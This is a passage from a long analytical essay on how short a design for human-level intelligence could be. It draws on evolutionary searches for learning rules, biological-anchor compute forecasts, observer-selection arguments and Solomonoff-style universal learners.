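But inherited wiring can mature long after birth, so a human baby's helplessness could mean either that the baby is a nearly blank learner or that it has a great deal of inherited structure that has yet to develop. Mice are born blind and helpless, yet an oldfield mouse digs its species' burrow at 17 days without practice. Human puberty arrives more than a decade after birth, and nobody has to learn it.

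Zador notes that an animal's innate skills have to pass through the genomic bottleneck, whereas engineers can copy every weight of a trained network into a new one. Even if one machine needed a long period of learning to become competent, its copies could be competent from the start.

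## Computer searches for learning rules: long searches, short results

The genomic bottleneck algorithm copies a trained network's weights back into its code, which natural selection cannot do. Other computer searches work more like natural selection. They vary a population of candidate learning rules, measure how well each one trains a network, and keep the better ones. The amount of computation they used is on record and anyone can inspect the resulting rules, so these searches directly test whether a long search must produce a complex design.

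### Learning algorithms from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve complete learning programs, starting from empty ones. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. It could use 65 mathematical operations, which the researchers chose because students typically learn them by the end of high school. None came from machine learning. In each cycle, the search removed the oldest program from a population, picked a few others at random and copied the best of these. It then made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction.

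The main task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. In these experiments, 10,000 processes ran for five days, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. Even at the lower speed, that makes

10,000 × 2,000 × 432,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹² programs.

The best program classified 84.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler standard method. After some tidying, its code was short enough to print in a figure beside two of its ancestors. The program used several techniques engineers already knew, such as adding noise to the input, scaling every correction to the same length, and combining the weights from all stages of training.

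The searches also adapted programs to their circumstances. When programs had only ten passes through the data, they evolved to shrink their corrections as training went on, which is standard practice among engineers. This happened in all 30 searches with ten passes, but in only 3 of 30 with a hundred.

A separate and much easier search rediscovered backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, which sends error signals back through the layers. The researchers allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the number of instructions in advance. The resulting program, which includes the network itself, has 14 instructions.

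### Why a short program can be expensive to find

There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, so finding a particular n-bit program by guessing blindly takes about 2ⁿ tries. That is about a million tries for 20 bits, a trillion for 40 and 10³⁰ for 100.

Usually many different programs do the same job, which makes the search easier. Real and colleagues measured this effect by generating random programs and counting the good ones. On the simplest task, fitting a straight-line relationship, about one program in 10⁷ did better than a standard hand-written method. On the hardest task of this kind, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹². Singling out one of those takes log₂10¹² ≈ 40 bits of information, the amount in five characters of text. One processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to find one.

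Selection shortens a search when partly correct solutions score higher than wrong ones. If a lock showed how many bits of a 100-bit password were right, someone could change one bit at a time and finish in about 100 attempts. Actual searches fall between this case and blind guessing. In experiments by Real and colleagues, evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

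### The Lion optimiser in bits

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimiser, the part of a training program that turns errors into changes of weight. They started from AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, and let evolution rearrange it using 45 mathematical functions. The result, which they named Lion, consists of three short formulas:

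u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

w ← w − η(u + λw)

Here w is a weight and g is its gradient, which gives the direction of change that would increase the error. The term m is a running average of past gradients, and η and λ are constants. The sign function keeps only the direction of the correction, so u is always +1, −1 or 0.

Each search used 100 of Google's TPU chips for about three days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to evaluate only 20,000 to 30,000, because the rest duplicated earlier ones. The whole project took about 3,000 chip-days, which implies about ten searches and some 250,000 evaluated programs in total.

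Lion takes six statements in the language of the search. To write one down, we have to pick one of 45 functions, which takes log₂45 ≈ 5.5 bits. If we also allow for two inputs and one output, each chosen from eight variables, that adds 3 × 3 = 9 bits. With ten bits for each of the three constants, the rule comes to

6 × 14.5 + 3 × 10 = 117 bits,

or about 15 bytes. Now compare the search. Since log₂250,000 ≈ 18, that many blind guesses could be expected to find only about 18 bits of design, and finding all 117 bits blindly would take more than 10³⁵ guesses.

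The search started from AdamW, which already contained four of Lion's six statements, and this explains part of the difference. The other two statements and the constants still take 59 bits to specify. That figure overstates the difficulty of finding them, since slightly different constants would have worked about as well, but partial credit must also have helped. When Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million random programs on a version of the task that needed less compute, even the best was far worse than AdamW.

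AdamW takes eight statements in the same language, not counting one that only scales the learning rate. The search started from AdamW and, after 3,000 chip-days and some tidying, produced a shorter rule.

Lion was also useful, cutting the computation for training some image models by up to a factor of five. In the largest language experiments, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with an established optimiser, but they did slightly better on other tests. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that optimisers discovered on small tasks need careful checking at full scale, and the Lion searches show why. In half of 50 searches, the leading programs soon started doing worse on larger tasks while still improving on the small ones, so searching beyond that point only fitted them more closely to the conditions of the test.

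### A learning rule that is itself a network

A reinforcement-learning rule that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) is the best counterexample to the idea that such searches end in a few simple lines. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. In most methods, the learning program, called an agent, predicts something that people have defined, such as the reward it can expect after a given move. DeepMind's agents also made predictions with no assigned meaning, and a search determined what those predictions should be about.

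They used a second neural network, the meta-network, to train the agents. It took each agent's rewards and predictions as input and determined how the agent's behaviour and predictions should change. At first its weights were random, so its updates were useless. It trained many agents at once, each in its own game. The researchers then calculated how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would affect the agents' success, adjusted the weights accordingly, and repeated the process.

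The first version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari video games, and a second, Disco103, using 103 games. Both could train new agents in games that were not used in the discovery. Oh and colleagues report that the rule matches or beats the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more games. Some of the predictions without assigned meaning turned out to anticipate large rewards.

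Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that the search for the learning rule Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, or about 14 years on a single core. Gaspard also tested the rule on small agents with short training, conditions unlike those in which it was found, and it beat DQN, a standard hand-designed method, on only two of six tasks.

The rule is a long list of weights, with no short, readable formula. The engineers fixed the length of that list before the search began, so it isn't evidence that long searches produce long designs. The useless random network had as many weights as the finished one. Gaspard's own experiment also began with a random meta-network, and used sixteen artificial games that were random neural networks. The search improved the meta-network's teaching on all 26 test games without changing the number of weights, though DQN still did better on most of the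 games.

The shortest description of the rule may be shorter than the list of its weights. Oh and colleagues made the whole discovery process deterministic, so the discovery code, the games and the starting settings together determine every weight. These three things are a complete description of the rule, though a logically deep one, since recovering the weights means running the search again. Whether this description is shorter than the list depends on how much code the games need.

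Nobody has shown that a short formula could replace this network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that symbolic formulas scale poorly to learning rules that have many inputs or their own memory. This could mean that the best such rules have no short form, or only that current methods can't find one.

### Searches guided by language models

The newest searches replace random changes with suggestions from large language models, and they need far fewer candidates. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had models write complete learning rules as code. To encourage new ideas, they banned several standard mechanisms, including the usual ways of estimating future reward from an agent's own predictions. Each population produced only 24 new rules per generation for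 ten generations. But testing one rule meant training agents 25 times, so a generation took about 30 hours on four processors. After the researchers tuned the constants, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms.

The quality of the suggestions made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is a very good score on all five tasks, searches using GPT-5.2 ended at 0.65 to 0.69, and searches using Claude 4.5 Opus ended at 0.37 to 0.47.

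In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from working algorithms and let a language model edit up to five of their parts. In each search, they gave about 230 candidates a short trial and fully trained only the few that did best. The average score rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The gains were smaller when the search began from stronger code, with a median of 2.6% on nine tasks. Some results were also very unstable. On one robot task, three training runs of the same winning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

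Separate searches repeatedly made the same few changes. In 24 of the 26 best programs, the search had replaced the squared error with a "robust" one. Under squared error, a mistake ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so one very wrong estimate can disrupt training. A robust error makes large mistakes count roughly in proportion to their size. The change takes a line or two of code. Li and colleagues think this agreement reveals mechanisms that are useful in general. They may be right, since some of the programs also worked on tasks they had not evolved on. But the searches relied on a language model that was presumably trained on many descriptions of robust errors, so they may agree partly because the model tends to suggest the same changes.

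Blind guessing with 230 candidates would find about 8 bits of design. These searches achieve more because people had already done most of the searching. Researchers took decades to develop the algorithms that the searches start from, and the language models have learned from that research. The models now do roughly the job that Turing gave to the human experimenter. The number of trials therefore depends heavily on where a search starts and who proposes the changes, and is a poor guide to the length of the result.

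### Why mutation favours simple forms

Natural selection works without such an adviser, but random mutation already favours simple forms. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey hitting keys at random on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 characters. But if the string is "01" repeated 500 times and the monkey is typing into a computer, a 21-character program will print it, and the chance of typing that program is 1 in M²¹.

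Genes resemble the program more than the printed string, because growth turns them into a body. A simple form requires only a few parts of the genome to be just so. The rest can vary freely, so a great many genomes produce the same form. For a form p, the probability of getting it from a random genome obeys

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) is an approximate description length and a and b are constants for the system in question. Roughly speaking, each extra bit of description cuts the limit on the probability by a fixed factor.

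Johnston and colleagues tested this with simulated tiles that stick together according to instructions in a string of bits. Sixteen tiles can form 13,079,255 different shapes. The simulation treated them all as equally fit, so selection did not favor any of them. Yet the 17 most symmetrical shapes, about one in a million, made up roughly 30% of the outcomes. They found a similar bias in real clusters of proteins and in the folds of natural RNA molecules.

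If brains follow the same pattern, mutation would produce a repeated circuit, like the one Mountcastle proposed for the cortex, much more often than it would produce hundreds of unrelated ones. It isn't clear that they do. Johnston and colleagues say the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, and the brain's wiring is surely one of those. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the same bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", computer drawings that grow from a few simple genes, but says clear evidence from the growth of real animals will probably be much harder to get. Even if mutation favors simple circuits, a simple one may not be good enough, and a complicated circuit could still spread if it gave animals a large advantage.

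### Fewer rules, reached by way of many

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, used simulated robots to test how many learning rules a network needs. They began with a network of 12,288 connections, each of which changed according to its own version of Hebb's rule. Each version had five adjustable numbers, making 61,440 in all. During evolution, the researchers repeatedly merged rules that had become similar, until 384 rules were left, with 1,920 numbers in total.

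On robot bodies new to the networks, the average score rose from 2,173 to 2,267. That gain is within the normal variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that cutting the number of rules by a factor of 32 did no harm. The whole description shrank by a factor of only about twelve, because it must also record which rule each connection uses. At four bytes per number, the original rules take 246 kilobytes, while the merged rules take about 8 kilobytes and the record of assignments another 13.

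Networks that started with only 500 rules did less well, scoring 1,931. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020) says this is probably because it is hard to improve a shared rule before deciding which connections will use it, and hard to decide that before the rules work well. The easiest way to find a short design may therefore be to start with a much longer one and shorten it.

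### How much of the brevity came from the experimenters

A defender of the argument from evolution can object that people made these results short. Chen and colleagues included some of their 45 functions to keep programs compact, and they preferred Lion to other successful programs partly because it was simple. In *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, the search for brain-like learning rules allowed only compact formulas so that people could understand the results. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), such limits are common because a search through unrestricted code tends to produce programs that are invalid or break easily, but a narrow language yields only variations on known methods. Real and colleagues tried to remove human preferences from their search but admit that some remained.

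The length of a rule as short as Lion depends heavily on the language it is written in. Its 117 bits leave out the definitions of the functions it uses, which would take far more space than the rule. Lion is also only one part of a learner, since the gradients, the network and the training data are all supplied to it. Even so, the definitions of 45 ordinary mathematical functions should fit in some tens of kilobytes, far less than the 5 to 25 megabytes of the genome that might be used for the brain.

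The other half of the objection is that evolution adds patches and never removes the useless ones. The computer searches support this. By the end of a typical Lion search, about 70% of a program's statements did nothing. Chen and colleagues let the search keep them because each mutation changed only one statement, so useless statements could serve as steps towards a larger change. Removing them from Lion's ancestor left 12 statements, so the raw program had about 40 if it was typical. The researchers then cut the 12 to six, partly by deleting operations that made no difference to the results.

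Real and colleagues found a subtler kind of clutter. An evolved program might set its learning rate by multiplying an unrelated quantity by itself, because the result happened to suit the training tasks. Someone had to recognise the coincidence and replace the calculation with an ordinary constant. In nature no one makes such corrections, so a useless part disappears only if losing it helps the animal or chance eliminates it, and an accident that other parts have come to rely on may stay for good.

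The premise that long selection yields intricate design is partly right, so we should expect the genome's instructions for the brain to be longer and messier than necessary. But the argument works only if the mess is essential to thinking, and in Lion's case about 34 of some 40 statements were unnecessary. DeepMind's network leaves open the possibility that some excellent learning rules are long. None of these searches was for a learner with human abilities, so they can't show that a short one exists. Even if one does, it could be so rare that engineers would take longer to find its few dozen bytes than to write a rule of several megabytes.

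## Reading difficulty off evolution's timetable

A design can be short and still very hard to find. Several researchers have used the time evolution took to try to infer how hard the human design was to find. They assume that abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to design.

### Old skills and new ones

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reading of the timetable in the 1980s. He reckoned that the brain's sensory and motor regions embody a billion years of experience, but that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In a passage that Zador quotes, Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He concluded that reasoning isn't very difficult in itself and only seems so when people do it. Seeing and walking seem easy because people are extremely good at them.

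Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, used evolution's timetable in a 1991 essay to argue that AI researchers should start with complete, simple creatures. He noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them.

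Zador applies the same reasoning to mammals. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so he suspects that the step from mouse to human intelligence is smaller than the step from the AI of 2019 to mouse intelligence.

If Moravec is right, machines could become good at reasoning before they become good at seeing or moving. Brooks and Zador expected reasoning to be easy to add once the older skills were in place. So far, Moravec's prediction has held up better, since AI reached advanced reasoning before it was as capable as a mouse. By late 2026, language models were proving new theorems in research mathematics. Robots had learned to load a dishwasher, a task Zador listed in 2019 as beyond machines, but they still could not move through a tree as well as a squirrel.

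Brooks and Zador have a partial defence, because language models learned from text written by people with bodies and may have indirectly acquired some of the older foundation from it. The slow progress of robots also doesn't prove that movement is intrinsically harder than reasoning. Developers had trillions of words to train on but far fewer recordings of hands at work, so the order in which machines gained these skills may partly reflect how much data was available for each.

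The dates are also a poor measure of how much natural selection went into producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. An ability may therefore appear late because its benefits didn't outweigh these drawbacks earlier, however easy it was to design.

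### Evolution's computation

One can count the computation that evolution used instead of the years it took. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most influential estimate of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She tried to predict how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the task with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and assumed developers would use the methods of 2020.

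Her evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She dates these to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, she assumes, the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm such as *C. elegans*, and its nervous system performed about 10,000 arithmetic operations per second. With 10²¹ animals alive at any time, the total is

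10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world at about 10²⁵ and assume that a very simple model of a neuron needs 1,000 operations per second. Over a billion years, that makes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, roughly 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists this omission among the criticisms of Cotra's estimate.

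Engineers could also avoid much of evolution's waste. Cotra notes that the size of an animal population depends on what its habitat can support, and may be far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of an animal's design, since a well-designed animal can die by accident. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough, but gave only a 10% chance that the requirement was close to that amount.

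The genome anchor, to which she also gave 10%, is closer to a claim about description length. It assumes that a transformative model would have about as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes, which is 750 million. The model would perform 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for a human brain. Training would have to optimise some ability that shows its worth only over a long period, such as learning a new skill, so each trial would last about five years of the model's experience, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. With roughly one trial per parameter, the total is

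10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ operations,

which agrees with the median that Epoch AI gives in its summary of the forecast. If only the 5 to 25 megabytes that might describe the brain mattered, the same calculation would give between 8 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹.

Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build such a model. A standard network running at this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times as many. To manage with so few, researchers would have to know much more about how a short code develops into a brain, or invent an equally good code of their own. She also tested the idea on mice, whose genomes are about the same size as ours. She supposed that a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might learn new video games as well as a person. If the genome anchor were right, training such a network would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but nobody had done it.

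Both anchors are far larger than the amount of computation used to train current models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this includes the later stages of training. A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

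| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Largest known training run, mid-2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Genome anchor | 10³³ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

The anchors assume the training methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for improvements since then. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that better algorithms have roughly tripled training efficiency each year. Over six years, that is a 729-fold gain (3⁶), so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve about as much as 7 × 10²⁸ would have in 2020. The genome anchor is still about 14,000 times larger than that, and the evolution anchor is more than a trillion times larger.

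So developers did not have to repeat anything like evolution's computation to get the abilities that models have now. But evolution still contributed, because it produced the brains of the people who designed the networks and wrote the training text. Some abilities that current models lack might also take much more computation. The comparison covers only the computation used in the search, not the length of the design.

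Cotra's median forecast for a transformative model was about 2050, which now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was closer to 200%. The people designing these algorithms were doing part of the search that the evolution anchor assigns to brute computation.

### The argument from flight

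Even a perfect estimate of evolution's effort would not show whether the brain's complexity was necessary. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this complexity is almost no evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. He says his brain would look the way it does even if a simple neural network ten times its size were enough for human-level AI.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why evolution might build complexity into a brain. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, so packing clever modules into a small brain works better. A longer childhood would supply more experience but also give predators more time, so instincts are useful. Evolution is already testing millions of individuals, so small refinements are easy to find. And an animal whose capable brain started as a blank slate might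 not care about reproducing. Kokotajlo suspects that most of the brain's complexity may serve to keep an animal pursuing goals that evolution favors, which is similar to what Byrnes and Marblestone say about the brain's steering circuits.

In terms of probability, the argument is that

P(intricate brain | a simple design would do) ≈ P(intricate brain | no simple design would do).

An observation that two hypotheses predict equally well gives no reason to prefer either, and one they predict almost equally well gives little. If no simple design could produce human-level thinking, the human brain has to be intricate. If a simple design could, evolution might still have had a 90% chance of producing an intricate brain. The brain's intricacy would then raise the odds that no simple design works by a factor of only about 1.1. If mutation's bias towards simple forms cut the 90% chance to 50%, the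 factor would be 2, which is still modest evidence.

Birds are Kokotajlo's example of an evolved design that engineers did not have to copy. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many unexplained features of bird flight, including how a buzzard steers and soars without flapping. Engineers then built aeroplanes that could not flap and used far more energy than birds. Kokotajlo had a research assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' experiments determined who flew first, but that powered flight would have arrived in the same decade without them.

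He infers that anyone who points to a special property of the brain has to show both that human-level AI needs the property and that engineers won't work it out soon after they have enough computing power. He thinks someone could make a respectable case of this kind about the brain's ability to learn from little data. They would have to show that slow learners can't do jobs such as running a company, where mistakes are costly and conditions change, and that larger networks alone won't close the gap with the brain.

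The best reply is that the comparison with flight assumes we know the key variable. For aeroplanes it was the engine's power-to-weight ratio, but that is much easier to see in hindsight. Kokotajlo assumes that the key variables for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training. He has an imaginary sceptic raise this objection, and admits in a footnote that he hasn't said why these are the right variables. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent than flight. Physicists have known since the 1950s which temperatures, densities and confinement times a reactor needs, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

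Developments since he wrote partly support his choice of variables. Larger training runs have produced more capable models, as he expected, but figures that IT之家 reports from Kaplan show that another variable also matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, with errors of about 0.904 and 0.902. On an index of general ability, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes gaps like this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training, so a forecaster who tracked only the initial training would have missed most of the difference.

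Flight is only one case, and the simple design worked there. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like a wider study of technologies with counterparts in nature. His argument removes a reason to expect a long description, but it doesn't show that a short design exists.

### Why observers always find success

The philosopher David Chalmers went further and reasoned that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers could probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this ignores an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. However unlikely intelligence is to evolve, every evolved civilisation will find that it did evolve on its own planet.

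They contrast two possibilities. If intelligence is "non-hard", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce such brains. If it is "hard", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces them. In either case, the inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would find an unbroken chain of ancestors behind them.

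Whether our existence is evidence for one over the other depends on an unsettled problem in probability theory. Suppose a fair coin determines how many people exist, each in a numbered room: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. A woman who knows this learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she sees her number, so seeing it brings the odds back to even.

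Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because all evolved observers live on planets where it did. The self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve, because that many more planets would then contain people like us. Hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as a possible objection to the self-indication assumption, which also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. They therefore look for evidence that would count even under the self-sampling assumption.

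### Intelligence in other lineages

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors. An ability that also evolved in other lineages probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans could have evolved without. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of 100% by a hundred.

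Several animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree are clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

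In 2025, studies of developing brains strengthened the case for birds. Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar sensory circuits, but the neurons at matching points form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain, which suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately. Zaremba, Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron (which quieten other cells) with mammals and reptiles, but that many of birds' excitatory neurons have diverged.

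Most of the bird forebrain also lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex. Planning and toolmaking therefore don't require the layout that mammals evolved, which weakens the claim that a machine must copy it. But birds and mammals inherited neurons and a basic forebrain from a common ancestor, and evolution might have needed great luck to produce those.

Shulman and Bostrom make the same reservation about octopuses. Nervous systems like ours may have evolved only once in the history of the Earth, so every clever animal could owe its intelligence to the same rare event. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but those lineages had all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins. Other animals' brains, such as a crow's, might also be hard to build up to human level. A chess program, for comparison, beats every human at chess, but its method doesn't extend to most other tasks.

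Slides published by MIRI, an AI research institute, list three interpretations that fit the evidence from these animals: human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or the common ancestor may have had, by luck, a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The first species to reach human level spreads everywhere and becomes the dominant tool-user, which may prevent any other species from following. So the fact that only humans have reached it may not be evidence for a hard step at the end.

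### Hard steps and the length of lucky designs

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the history leading to humans included several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. His model has a surprising consequence for anyone who reads difficulty off dates. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a time T. On the rare planets where they all happen in time, each takes on average

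T / (n + 1),

however hard it is. A step that is a million times less likely than another takes just as long on average, because the planets where it took longer have no observers. The same formula gives the average time left over at the end. If Earth remains habitable for 5 billion years in all and about 1 billion remain, the best fit is four hard steps.

In 2025, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argued that there may have been no hard steps. Complex animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little of it. Humans may have appeared roughly when the environment first allowed them to. Mills and colleagues add that an innovation that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, but the other lineages died out. Or the first success may have kept later ones from getting started. Defenders of Carter can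 answer that the mere possibility of these explanations isn't evidence that they are true. Single-celled lineages that died out billions of years ago have left few traces that could settle the matter.

Under either account, a long wait is weak evidence of difficulty, but a short wait is more informative. With four hard steps in 5 billion years, the chance that a given step takes 6 million years or less is about 4 × 6 million / 5 billion, or roughly 1 in 200. Humans separated from chimpanzees only about 6 million years ago, which is evidence against a hard step that could only begin after the split. This supports Moravec's view that abstract reasoning was a small addition.

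*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, suggests that intelligence might have an easy part, which natural selection improves gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the description length and appears all at once, by luck. A crude version of the hard part could have done the job until a good version appeared, so the wait for the good version could have begun long before there were any apes.

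But luck can supply only a short design. Each further bit halves the chance of a lucky hit, so an event with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ accounts for

log₂10¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3,300 bits,

or about 415 bytes. Even luck that extreme covers a tiny fraction of the 5 to 25 megabytes that might describe the brain. Gradual selection must have accumulated nearly all of any longer design. If human intelligence did depend on one wildly improbable jump, the part that made the difference would fit in a paragraph of text.

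## What theorems say about how simple a general learner can be

If luck can supply only a short design, it matters how short a capable learner's design could be. Some mathematicians have defined very simple learners that can learn almost anything, while others have proved limits that apply to all simple learners.

### What the data can supply

The case for a compact learner starts from the earlier inequality, K(learned product) ≤ K(learner) + K(experience) + c, where c is a constant. It holds because anyone who has the learner and the data can rerun the learning. For example, an artificial network with a billion weights fills 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. If it learned from 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, the photographs take up 154 megabytes. The training code, including the number that seeds its random choices, might add 10 kilobytes. A program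 of about 154 megabytes, nearly all of it photographs, can therefore reproduce all 4 gigabytes of weights.

A similar calculation is possible for a person. The list of an adult brain's connections came to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Suppose the senses deliver 10 million bits per waking second. Someone who is awake two thirds of the time receives, in 32 years,

10⁷ × 6.7 × 10⁸ = 6.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

So experience could in principle account for every connection. The part of the genome that might describe the brain is 5 to 25 megabytes, or at most 2 × 10⁸ bits, which adds little to the total.

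Turned around, the inequality gives a lower limit on the learner:

K(learner) ≥ K(learned product) − K(experience) − c.

To prove from an adult brain that the learner was complex, someone would have to show that the brain contains more information than experience and chance could have put there. Nobody can currently do this. Both large figures above are only upper limits, because much of a person's experience and much of the brain's wiring are repetitive.

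The inequality doesn't show that a short learner can be any good, though, because it also holds for a program that stores its data and learns nothing.

### Two learners that fit in a line

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a predictor that succeeds at almost any sequence of bits, and bits can encode any kind of observation. Every possible program gets a weight of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves the weight. (Solomonoff's programs mark their own endings, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The score of a sequence x is

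M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To predict the next bit, compare the score of x followed by 0 with the score of x followed by 1, and bet on the higher.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, this predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. That program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and is never eliminated, because it always matches the observations. The predictor follows the majority of the remaining weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of it. After m mistakes, the total is at most 2⁻ᵐ, but it can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so m cannot exceed 1,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's more general result, which also covers worlds where chance plays a part. The predictor's probabilities rapidly approach the true ones, provided that some program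 can calculate the true ones.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends the idea to an agent that acts and receives rewards. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

Σ 2^(−length(q)) × R(q, π),

where the sum covers every program q that could be the agent's world, given everything that has happened so far, and R is the total reward π would earn in that world up to some fixed time. That one line covers learning, planning and exploration.

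No computer can run Solomonoff's learner or Hutter's. Calculating M requires knowing which programs will eventually print the next bit and which will run forever without printing it, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Description length is the length of a program, so these learners, which have no program, have no description length in this sense. Solomonoff and Hutter showed that the idea of a general learner is simple, but anyone building one needs a program that can run.

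### Legg's lower bound

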